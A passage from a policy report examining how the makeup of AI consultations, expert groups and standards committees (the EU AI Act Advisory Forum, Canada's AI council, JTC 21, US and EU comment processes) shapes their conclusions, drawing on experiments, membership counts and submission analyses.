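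Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it in mixed groups, by 1.8 points, from 4.3 to 6.1. Opponents who talked only to other opponents also became more favourable, by about 0.7 points, although the theory of polarisation predicts the reverse. Sitting with supporters therefore moved opponents by about one extra point out of 14. Supporters hardly changed in mixed groups and became slightly more favourable among themselves.

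Much of that difference had faded three weeks later. Right after the discussions, 14 of the 44 opponents in mixed groups had moved to the favourable side, compared with 6 of the 42 in like-minded groups. After three weeks the figures were 13 and 11. The mixed groups also happened to include somewhat more extreme opponents, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle when researchers measure them again, so even the initial difference may be slightly too large.

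In a Deliberative Poll, a sample of the public receives balanced information and discusses an issue in small moderated groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 of these polls, with 2,601 pairings of a group and an issue. It placed attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured whether each group's average became more extreme, as in a move from 0.6 to 0.7, or more moderate, as in a move from 0.6 to 0.5. It also measured whether groups moved towards the initial views of their male, better-educated and richer members. Groups did not routinely or strongly polarise or move towards those members' views. On average, they moved slightly towards moderation and away from the views of the advantaged. One of the four researchers, James Fishkin, invented the Deliberative Poll and so has a stake in the result, but the finding fits the smaller Finnish experiments.

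A ministry roundtable usually has a chair but rarely has trained moderators, balanced briefings or rules about justifying one's view. In this respect it may resemble the Colorado groups more than a Deliberative Poll.

### Politicians among citizens

The Irish Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 seated 66 randomly selected citizens beside 33 politicians, who had a personal stake in some of the questions. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, examined whether the politicians dominated and found that they apparently did not. Only 14 per cent of citizens' survey responses, and 9 per cent of politicians', expressed agreement that some participants tended to dominate. Politicians were a third of the members and made 39 per cent of the recorded contributions at the discussion tables. Trained facilitators ran those tables, and members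 voted by secret ballot, which kept parties from enforcing a common line.

The politicians were generally more willing than the citizens to change the constitution. The main exception was the electoral system under which they had been elected. Over the meetings on that subject, 25 per cent of the members who had favoured reform came to oppose it, and 18 per cent of the opponents came to support it. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the politicians probably influenced this one outcome. The evidence is suggestive at best, because no citizens-only convention considered the same question, and a statistical analysis of the surveys from each weekend found no significant effect.

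In 2015, the University of Westminster's *Democracy Matters* partners organised two pilot assemblies on devolving power within England, one in Sheffield with citizens only and one in Southampton with citizens and local politicians. Eichler (2016) reports 45 members in each, including 15 politicians in Southampton, but the Local Government Association's *Case study* lists only 32 citizens in Sheffield. Citizens in Southampton were more likely than those in Sheffield to feel that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians.

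According to the trade magazine Public Sector Executive, the Sheffield assembly voted for a Yorkshire-wide body that could raise taxes and make laws, and the Southampton assembly voted for a directly elected body covering Hampshire and the Isle of Wight. Any difference in ambition may not be due to the politicians, because the assemblies discussed different regions and people in Yorkshire may want more self-government than people in Hampshire.

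### Experiments on AI policy

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied who takes part in a consultation about AI while keeping everything else the same. At least two studies have had small groups work on AI policy, but for other purposes.

*Better Together?* (2024) examines how explanations of an AI system help lay people decide whether a public body should use it. In one group, made up of volunteers from a civil society organisation, only a minority favoured using the system at first. After one member remarked that AI was inevitable, another gave way for the sake of harmony, a third followed, and the group voted in favour. A prediction based on the members' affiliation would probably have been wrong, though this is a single group.

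*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, using AI agents that each represented an invented person. In 5,947 discussions, the agents divided a budget between four priorities, for example on AI and privacy. The researchers randomly varied how each agent argued, and measured its influence by how close the final budget came to what its person wanted. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those built on Claude Opus 5 rather than other models.

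If people behave similarly, two panels with the same membership could reach different conclusions because one company sent a better-prepared delegate. But language models may not argue the way officials and lobbyists do, and the researchers do not claim that their simulated people accurately predict human behaviour.

In an earlier round of the same project, which may be more relevant to expert groups, the agents had to write a policy statement instead of dividing a budget, and they agreed at the first opportunity in every discussion. Disagreement became visible only when money for one priority had to come from another. Expert groups on AI usually write prose, and they can satisfy every member by leaving out whatever they disagree about. A researcher who compared only the final reports might therefore miss a real effect of the panel's composition.

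### How far the results carry over

A medical panel answers a fairly narrow question, such as whether a treatment improves physical functioning in certain patients, and trials can show that its answer is wrong. Its members also mostly share the goal of helping patients get better. An AI panel choosing between a voluntary code and a binding law has no trials to consult, and its members may disagree about how much risk is acceptable as well as about the facts. Their starting positions are likely to be further apart than those of GPs and psychiatrists, so replacing a few members should change the panel's overall result more.

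The ties to industry also differ. The FDA committees' voting members were outside experts, some of whom also earned money from industry, and the industry representative had no vote. On an AI expert group, company employees can be full members who speak for their employer and may not have the authority to change their position during a meeting. The extra 10 per cent that Lurie and colleagues measured therefore probably understates the effect of giving companies their own seats.

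Results on persuasion are harder to transfer to expert groups. The Finnish participants were strangers who met for a day and represented no one, so they could change their minds more freely than a trade association's delegate can. Nearly all of these experiments measured private opinions or votes, whereas many expert groups have to agree on a joint text. None of the experiments tested the prediction that one reluctant member has as much effect as six when a group decides by consensus.

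An experiment on AI panels would be possible but expensive, because each panel produces only one conclusion. The invented ten-person panels from the theory section had average positions of 3.5 and 3.0 on the five-point scale. Suppose the conclusions of panels with the same mix of members still varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, because of personalities and luck. A researcher would then need about 31 panels of each kind, or 620 participants, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the half-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. More than a third of the participants would have to be willing company representatives. A government that compares the reports of two real expert groups has only one panel of each kind, which is too few to detect such a difference reliably.

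## Counts of who is invited

Critics of real consultations mostly count the members, because no government convenes thirty versions of the same expert group for comparison. Counting can reveal that a group is missing or that the membership breaches a legal duty of balance, but not what the expert group concluded.

### The balance that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act created an Advisory Forum to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states. Article 67 of the Act requires a membership "balanced with regard to commercial and non-commercial interests". The commercial members must also be balanced between small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and larger companies. The article lists five kinds of stakeholder (industry, start-ups, SMEs, civil society and academia) but sets no numbers for any.

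The Commission accepted applications for its AI advisory forum from July to 14 September 2025, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). On 1 June 2026 it announced 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026) describes them as the non-permanent members. FRA, the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations hold permanent seats, bringing the total to 179.

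In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, counts 36 representatives of registered non-profits among the Forum's 174 members, or 21 per cent. ECNL concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that advance rights and the public interest. It has a stake in this, since one of its staff sits on the Forum and it coordinates the human rights groups that want more say there.

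Whether civil society's 36 seats, about a fifth of the total, are too few depends on how one reads Article 67. If each of the five kinds of stakeholder it names should have an equal share, civil society should have about 35 seats. But three of the five (industry, start-ups and SMEs) are commercial, so equal shares would give business 60 per cent of the seats, which is hard to reconcile with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. If that balance means half each, the non-commercial side should have 87 seats.

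ECNL's figure does not show how close the Forum is to an even split, because universities and public research bodies also represent non-commercial interests, and many of them may not be registered as non-profits. If 51 of the other 138 members came from such institutions, the Forum would have 87 non-commercial members, which is half. The figure could also overcount non-commercial members, because trade associations are often non-profit in law and some of the 36 might speak for companies. The count is a good reason to check the full membership list against Article 67, but it does not prove a breach.

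The slow selection may have hurt civil society more than the number of seats did. ECNL points out that, while the Forum did not exist, the Commission was working on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, and the EU was negotiating changes to the Act. The Forum could not have contributed to that work, however balanced its membership.

### A small council with no designated seats

Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence is small enough to examine member by member. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 13 names without affiliations. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026), a report by the technology news site BetaKit, gives most of the affiliations.

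Two council members founded technology companies. Michelle Zatlyn co-founded Cloudflare, and Sanja Fidler, a former Nvidia laboratory head, started Veeda AI. Three more (Ajay Agrawal, Jordan Jacobs and Eric Lamarre) work in investment or consulting, so five members, or 38 per cent, come from business. The total is eight, or 62 per cent, with John Graham, who runs the fund that invests Canada's public pension contributions, Louis Vachon, a former bank chief, and Patrick Pichette, a former venture capitalist. But Pichette now heads a government agency and sits on the council ex officio, so he could equally count as a public official. The other five are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, the head of the research institute Mila, a senator and a former national security adviser.

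The critics' main complaint does not depend on any of these choices. AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, an open letter of October 2026, objects that no seat clearly belongs to civil society or community organisations. The government also announced no dedicated seats for Indigenous peoples, labour, disabled people or young people. The letter argues that the council therefore lacks knowledge of social policy, mental health and AI's environmental effects. It asks for new seats and a separate process with Indigenous governments.

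By ECNL's measure, two of the 13 members would qualify, because Mila and LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Bengio founded, are both non-profits. The critics count none, because they are looking for people who answer to a community, and a research institute does not.

Adding such seats might not satisfy everyone. An earlier Canadian task force, which advised on the national AI strategy in 2025, included a public sector union and the First Nations Technology Council. Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reports that campaigners still called it "industry-dominated".

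### How the coding decides the result

The number of industry members in a group can depend heavily on how a researcher defines industry. One example is the count of witnesses at the six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. However, the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels each one, so anyone can recount them under a different definition.

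| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives of OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft | 5 | 24% |
| Also the heads of three start-ups | 8 | 38% |
| Also people whom Leach labels as both technology industry and research | 11 | 52% |
| Also people whom Leach labels as formerly in the technology industry | 13 | 62% |
| Also news and broadcasting businesses and their associations | 16 | 76% |

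Industry has a minority of the witnesses in the second row and a clear majority in the fourth, although both rows count the same people. A critic and a defender of the hearings could therefore each cite an accurate count that supports their view.

Each step down the table requires a judgement about what the label is for. Leach notes that Bengio, one of the three witnesses with mixed labels, signed the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Including him makes sense if the count is meant to find financial or professional ties, but it makes the count worse at predicting who will argue for light rules. The small effect of industry ties on US drug committees suggests that an academic with company funding should not count as a company representative.

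Former employees are even harder to classify. Two of them, Helen Toner and William Saunders, testified at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives", and were useful to the senators because they knew the industry and no longer had to defend it. The label "former employee" would also cover someone who had just left an AI company to join a lobbying firm.

Trade associations represent business, but not always the businesses that a new rule would restrict. The two at the hearing on journalism spoke for news publishers and broadcasters, many of whom want AI companies to pay for the articles they train on, so on that subject they are closer to the campaigners than to OpenAI.

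Small firms can also have their own interests, which is why Article 67 treats them as a separate group. Reality Defender, one of the three start-ups, sells tools for detecting deepfakes and would probably gain customers from a law that required platforms to detect them. But not every start-up favors regulation. Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, another of the three, told the senators that something had to be done but warned them against a "state-driven approach".

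No single row in the table is the correct one, but a researcher can reduce their own discretion by fixing the definition before counting, applying it to every body compared, and publishing each person's label. Leach published the labels, but ECNL published only a total, so recoding its count requires going back to the membership list.

Leach also argues that the senators adopted the industry's way of talking about AI, for example as something inevitable. Some of the evidence for this is weak. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have got it from Dally. They may both have been repeating a common phrase.

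### Standards committees without a membership list

The AI Act states in general terms what a high-risk system must do and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards organisations. These standards are soft law, but a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Most companies will probably follow them.

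The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. They do not publish its membership, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore assembled its own list, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who said they were members. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) found 143 people. The group also counted the members of national committees, which decide the positions that national delegations take to JTC 21, in three countries where membership is published.

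| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (European) | 143 | 38%, or 55% with consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not stated | Not stated |

Consultants are also hard to classify. Of the 143 people, 54 represent corporations and 24 represent consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory counts both groups as corporate to reach its headline figure of 55 per cent. It does so because consultants do not have to disclose who pays them, and because insiders told it that large companies hire consultants to gain a voice in countries where those companies have no office. But a consultant might also work for a public body. Without the consultants, the corporate share is 38 per cent.

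The count does not show that large technology firms hold many of the seats, although the investigation's subtitle is "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". Nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate members, about 13 people, work for US companies. That is 9 per cent of everyone on the list. The group also found four members from the Chinese company Huawei. More than half of the corporate members are European, and most of their companies sent one person each.

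The list is also incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts take part. If the number is exactly 200, the list is missing 57 of them. The combined share would be 39 per cent if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68 per cent if all of them did. Consultants may well advertise their membership online more than civil servants do, because they use LinkedIn to find clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online.

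The committee's secretariat did not answer the request for a list of participants. The Commission acknowledged in writing that industry representatives are the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society clearly has more experts in this work than in the standards work for other product safety laws. The European Ombudsman has since called on the Commission to make the process more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

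### What a seat is worth

Counting members gives each one equal weight, but the members of JTC 21 have very unequal influence. National delegations vote on the drafts. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have a legal right to take part, and receive EU money to do so, but cannot vote. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Someone with long experience of AI standards described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries, all seven of whom had the same line manager. If these accounts are typical, the few people who do the work matter more than the 55 per cent.

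A majority of seats does not guarantee a group the outcome it wants either. Large US companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard for managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with how a company organises itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The committee eventually went through the text line by line and kept only what fitted the Act. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that the delay suited the companies.

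The same case shows how a committee's mandate can matter as much as its membership. According to one expert who works on both committees, the international AI standards often contain only recommendations, because companies lobbied against costly requirements. JTC 21 has to write requirements, because only these can be used to show that a product complies with the Act. Its members are also more diverse than those of the international committee, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the mandate from that of the membership.

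The leadership of the EU's Advisory Forum is more evenly divided than its seats seem to be. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November 2026 the members elected one co-chair for each side: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. But the Forum gives its opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, and the Commission's AI Office proposed the first topics. Its clearest legal role may be in standards. The Commission must consult it when preparing a request for new ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

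Canada's prime minister will "play an active role" in setting the council's agenda, according to *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (Karadeglija, 2026). The government has already asked the council for advice on speeding up AI adoption, building up national champions, and safety. A council with six campaigners on it would have the same agenda, and ministers would still make the decisions. Counting only the new council's members also gives an incomplete picture of who advises the government, because two older advisory bodies remain in place, one of them devoted to AI safety, according to Canada's innovation ministry, ISED.

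Neither the Forum nor the council has existed long enough for anyone to compare its conclusions with its membership, as is possible for the EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI. For now, the counts support complaints about access better than claims about results.

Company members also bring knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. A firm that tests its AI systems for bias knows which tests are practical, and a committee that excluded such firms might lose expertise, as the US drug committees did, and write standards that nobody could apply. But when a standards committee has no draft to start from, a company can also offer its internal policy as the first one. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies do this because the closer a standard is to their own policy, the easier it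 is to comply. Such a policy can be the best technical starting point available and still let the company avoid changing anything.

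## Written submissions: what each group asks for

Written submissions show what each group wants, which a membership list cannot. Companies, universities and campaign groups answer the same call for comments, and most sign their answers, so researchers can compare the groups' positions and calculate how much a different mix of respondents would have changed the overall result.

### The EU's 2020 consultation

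In February 2020, about a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission published a White Paper with options for regulating AI. Anyone could answer its questionnaire until 14 June. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU.

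Six of the questions concerned "mandatory requirements" for AI. They covered the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Respondents rated the importance of each from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), and the researchers averaged the six ratings into a stringency score. They used six other questions to measure concern about harms such as discrimination, and scored them the same way.

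| Group | Share of the 505 | Concern about AI | Stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business (companies and business associations) | 39.8% | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 16.8% | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 21.6% | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other (including trade unions and public authorities) | 21.8% | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worry less about AI and want less stringent rules than every other group, and these differences are statistically significant. But the type of organisation explains only 18 per cent of the variation in stringency scores, so organisations of the same type often disagree. Technology companies scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that is not statistically significant.

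Businesses and academics differed most on human oversight (0.55 points) and least on information about a system's purpose (0.23 points). This may be because a company can write a description once, whereas oversight requires staff for as long as the system runs.

The gap also seems to widen in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, which Tallberg and colleagues measured with an index of start-ups, investment and business activity. The predicted score for businesses falls from 4.4 at the bottom of the index to 4.1 at the top, while the score for everyone else rises slightly, which implies that the gap grows from about 0.2 points to about 0.8. This finding is tentative because the pattern is statistically significant for concern about AI but not for stringency.

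### What a different mix would change

These scores allow an estimate of how a group's makeup affects its conclusion, assuming that the conclusion is the average of its members' views and that nobody changes their mind. With the mix of the 505 responses, the average is 0.398 × 4.18 + 0.168 × 4.54 + 0.216 × 4.72 + 0.218 × 4.76, or about 4.48. Changing one respondent group's share while the others keep their relative sizes gives a different average.

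| Mix of respondents | Average stringency score |
|---|---|
| No business | 4.68 |
| 40% business (the actual mix) | 4.48 |
| 80% business | 4.28 |
| Only business | 4.18 |

Doubling the business share lowers the average by 0.2 points, and even an all-business group would score only half a point lower than one with no businesses. Every mix still rates mandatory requirements as important. Replacing an academic and a campaigner with two company members lowers the average by 0.09 points with the real scores, compared with half a point in the invented ten-person panel from the theory section.

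In a country at the top of the AI index, where the gap may be 0.8 points, raising the share of businesses from zero to 80 per cent would lower the average by about 0.65. This effect is larger, but the average would still be above 4.

These figures probably understate the disagreement, for two reasons. First, the scale stops at 5, and the NGOs are already close to the top of it. A campaigner who wants some systems banned outright and one who only wants good records can both answer no higher than 5. Second, respondents rated how important a requirement is, not how demanding it should be. A company and a trade union may both give human oversight a 5 when the company means an annual review and the union means a person who checks every decision.

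Averages also hide the reluctant members who matter most when a group needs consensus. If four in five businesses scored 4.5 and the rest scored 2.9, the average would be 4.18, which is the actual business average. An organiser picking four of these businesses at random would have a 59 per cent chance of including at least one reluctant business, and with eight the chance would be 83 per cent. One reluctant member could pull an agreed text down to 2.9, far below any average in the table. The published averages do not show how many businesses were this reluctant.

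The written comments show a disagreement that does not appear in the scores. PICUM, an NGO that works on migrants' rights, wanted a trusted outside body to check compliance, "not on the basis of self-regulation". The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch warned that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". In Shaffer and Pollack's terms, these organisations disagreed less about obligation than about delegation, meaning who enforces a rule and with what consequences. Tallberg and colleagues conclude that businesses generally favoured fewer mandatory requirements and more self-regulation, but only the comments, not the scores, cover self-regulation directly.

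### Binding rules or self-regulation

The answers date from 2020, before ChatGPT and before the Commission had drafted any binding rules. A company could then endorse "human oversight" without knowing what it would cost. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, and about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for lighter rules. Later consultations asked about self-regulation more directly.

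The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU that drafts human rights treaties, held a consultation in 2021 on a possible binding framework for AI. According to ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), 75 per cent of the 260 respondents rejected the claim that self-regulation by companies protects human rights more efficiently than government regulation. For AI systems very likely to pose high risks, 5 per cent chose self-regulation, while most chose a law or a ban. Even for low-risk systems, 58 per cent chose a law and 28 per cent chose self-regulation.

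Civil society groups made up 31 per cent of the respondents and businesses 19 per cent. ECNL, which campaigns for binding rules, does not break down the answers by group, so the effect of this mix on the result is unknown. If businesses answered like everyone else, the mix had no effect. If no business rejected the claim, then about 93 per cent of the other respondents did, and in a consultation with 80 per cent businesses only 19 per cent would have rejected it. The White Paper scores suggest that the effect was between these extremes, but they come from a different question.

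In the United States, the clearest evidence comes from a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 the agency asked how to hold the makers and users of AI systems accountable. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) counts more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals. Of the roughly 175 institutional comments, 48 per cent were from industry, 37 per cent from non-profit advocacy groups and 15 per cent from academic and research organisations.

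Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an analysis by an AI company that also submitted a comment, found that companies and industry groups generally wanted self-regulation, while non-profits and academics more often wanted enforceable legal standards. ADP, a payroll company, recommended self-regulation or soft law for the near term because the field was young and rules might soon be out of date. Johnson & Johnson preferred a "find-and-fix" approach to errors over "find-and-fine". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's main business lobby, asked for a "voluntary, risk-based" process. Scholars at the Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis argued that audits and certificates would fail to create accountability without strong, enforceable consumer and civil rights protections.

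BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, read the same comments very differently. In an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it reported an "overwhelming consensus" that self-regulation was better than government standard-setting. It had read only a sample of the comments and did not explain how it chose the sample. It also had a stake in the findings, as did Imbue, which opposed the "risk-based" regulation that most companies wanted.

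The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because "self-regulation" can mean that industry helps write the technical standards or that nobody has to follow them. BBB National Programs itself reported that commenters disagreed over whether audits should be mandatory. Every group wanted to build on the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but some wanted to make it binding. If a non-profit wants engineers to write the standards and a regulator to enforce them, an analyst could count it as either for or against self-regulation.

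Industry also did not all oppose binding rules. According to BBB National Programs, many leaders in generative AI supported federal licences for high-risk systems, while other groups warned that licences would protect existing companies from competition. Stigler's theory of regulation would predict the leaders' support, although some developers may simply have thought licences would make AI safer.

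NTIA did not adopt the voluntary approach that most industry commenters wanted, although industry was the largest group among the institutions. Its full report, Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), makes eight non-binding recommendations, including that federal agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed. However, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety between the consultation and the report, so this recommendation may reflect the administration's policy more than the comments.

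The pattern was similar in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied the 10,068 published responses and read 45 of them closely. They found that the technology industry favoured minimal regulation, though not unanimously, while civil society emphasised safeguards and accountability. They also found that large technology companies generally lacked interest in safety, with Anthropic a notable exception.

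The grouping makes the contrast hard to interpret. "Civil society" includes individuals, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. A language model also discarded 485 comments for lack of meaningful policy input, including one commenter's statement that AI "has no place in the future of America". Although vague as a proposal, the statement expresses a clear opinion, and removing such comments may have made the public look more open to AI than it was.

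*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the responses with those in the finished plan. Individuals mostly raised the effects of AI on people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's topics, but this alone does not show that companies shaped it. The government and the companies may have agreed from the start, since the executive order that commissioned the plan had already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

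### Who supplies the evidence

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies' submissions contain most of the evidence, as might be expected if companies hold most of the knowledge about AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 consultations about AI by ten US federal agencies. After removing comments shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and files with no usable text, they had 2,664 comments.

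A language model then extracted each citation, and the researchers checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and sorted the commenters into six types. They compared how much each type of commenter cited in comments of the same length.

Compared with businesses, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Individuals cited about 40 per cent fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. This suggests a division of labour between firms and the associations that represent them.

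The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had done in public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference between types of organisation. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

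Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators with information. This is a fair reading of the citations, but their analysis tests only part of Wagner's theory. Wagner worried about the volume of what companies send, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. Much of the contact Wagner counted also took place before an agency had published a proposal to comment on. A company's most valuable knowledge may also be unpublished test results, which it can describe without citing anything.

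The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning advisers who widen the range of options, because they draw on many kinds of sources. But a campaign group can cite research, laws and news articles that all support its own demand. The researchers did not record which policy each comment supported, and they acknowledge that their measures do not directly show what role a commenter plays.

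The study also does not show whether the evidence had any effect. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by Alexander Love on 854 US federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love suggests that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court. Finding out whether submissions influenced the text of the EU's AI Act would require interviews and comparisons of drafts.

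### Who decides to answer

The mix of respondents differs greatly between consultations, partly because of how governments run them. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared a 2024 NTIA consultation on AI models with publicly available weights, a 2024 consultation on Colombia's AI roadmap and a 2023 Australian consultation on responsible AI. The table adds the three earlier consultations for which similar counts exist.

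| Consultation | Responses | From individuals | Business share of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU White Paper, 2020 | 1,216 | At least 11% | 40% |
| Council of Europe, 2021 | 260 | Not stated | 19% (of all responses) |
| US, AI accountability, 2023 | Over 1,440 | 87% | 48% |
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 510 (447 public) | 36% | 48% |
| US, open model weights, 2024 | 326 | 74% | 46% |
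| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 73 | 1% | 25% |

Colombia's science ministry kept its call for submissions open for just over a week and announced it mainly on its website and social media. More than half of the respondents were academics. Australia kept its call open for about two months, published a discussion paper and held roundtables and an online town hall. A public inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded welfare repayments, reported during the same period and may have encouraged people to take part. In the Council of Europe's consultation, civil society became the largest group of respondents after its representatives worked hard to publicise the consultation.

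The business share therefore depends on how many others answer, so it is a weak measure of how much industry cares about a subject. It may also have little effect on average scores. On the White Paper scores, raising the business share from 19 to 48 per cent would change the average by only 0.15 points.

Individuals' submissions are harder to use for counting opinions, because individuals can outnumber every other group and still represent only themselves. A separate analysis by Imbue found that individuals' comments in the 2023 NTIA consultation were overwhelmingly negative and focused more on jobs and copyright than on discrimination or uncontrollable AI. People who fear for their income have more reason to comment than people who are mildly pleased with a chatbot. Estimating what the public thinks requires a representative survey.

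NTIA said that one of its employees had read every comment, but its report hardly mentions copyright, one of the subjects individual commenters raised most, because other federal offices were already studying it. In Colombia, the ministry published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content unchanged. It told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and used relevant ones. Australia responded in more detail and set up a temporary expert group, partly because submissions had asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response to the comments.

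Arsenault and Kreps (2026) write in *Whose voice counts?* that language models could help ordinary people understand a dense proposal and write a useful answer, but that the organisations that already take part may be better placed to use the models.

### What respondents choose to say

Submissions are usually public, so respondents write for competitors, customers and journalists as well as officials. A company may rate human oversight as very important because a low rating would look bad, then argue against a specific oversight rule in a private meeting. A campaign group may answer 5 to everything because it expects officials to grant less than it asks for. Even if it thinks record-keeping matters less than a ban on facial recognition, it gains nothing by scoring record-keeping lower.

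Such tactics could considerably change the result of the reweighting. If businesses' private scores were half a point lower than their public ones and the other groups answered sincerely, the gap between them would be about one point rather than half a point. Raising the share of businesses from zero to 80 per cent would then lower the average by about 0.8 points instead of 0.4. If the other groups had also exaggerated by half a point, the gap would stay at about half a point and only the level of support would fall. The submissions contain no information about which case is closer to the truth.

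The wording of a consultation also limits what respondents can say. The stringency score covers only the six questions the Commission asked in 2020 about the importance of mandatory requirements, not its question about whether voluntary labelling would be useful for AI systems that are not high-risk. A company that wanted a voluntary code could answer those six with a low number or add a comment. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) instead invited views on "self-regulatory, regulatory, and other measures". Businesses told the Commission that mandatory requirements were important, and recommended self-regulation to NTIA. Some of that difference probably comes from the questions, and some may come from the three years between the consultations or the different political traditions of Europe and the United States.

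Open questions let respondents raise subjects that officials left out. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. They let the model add topics to the official list, and it found concerns about age verification, censorship by payment companies and the ownership of digital goods, which a questionnaire built on the official categories would not have recorded.

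## AI expert groups compared: members, mandate and conclusion

An expert group has to combine the wishes of companies, academics and campaigners in one document. Several groups on AI have left enough records to compare their members with their conclusions. Critics most often cite the group that advised the European Commission between 2018 and 2020.

### How many of the EU's experts came from business

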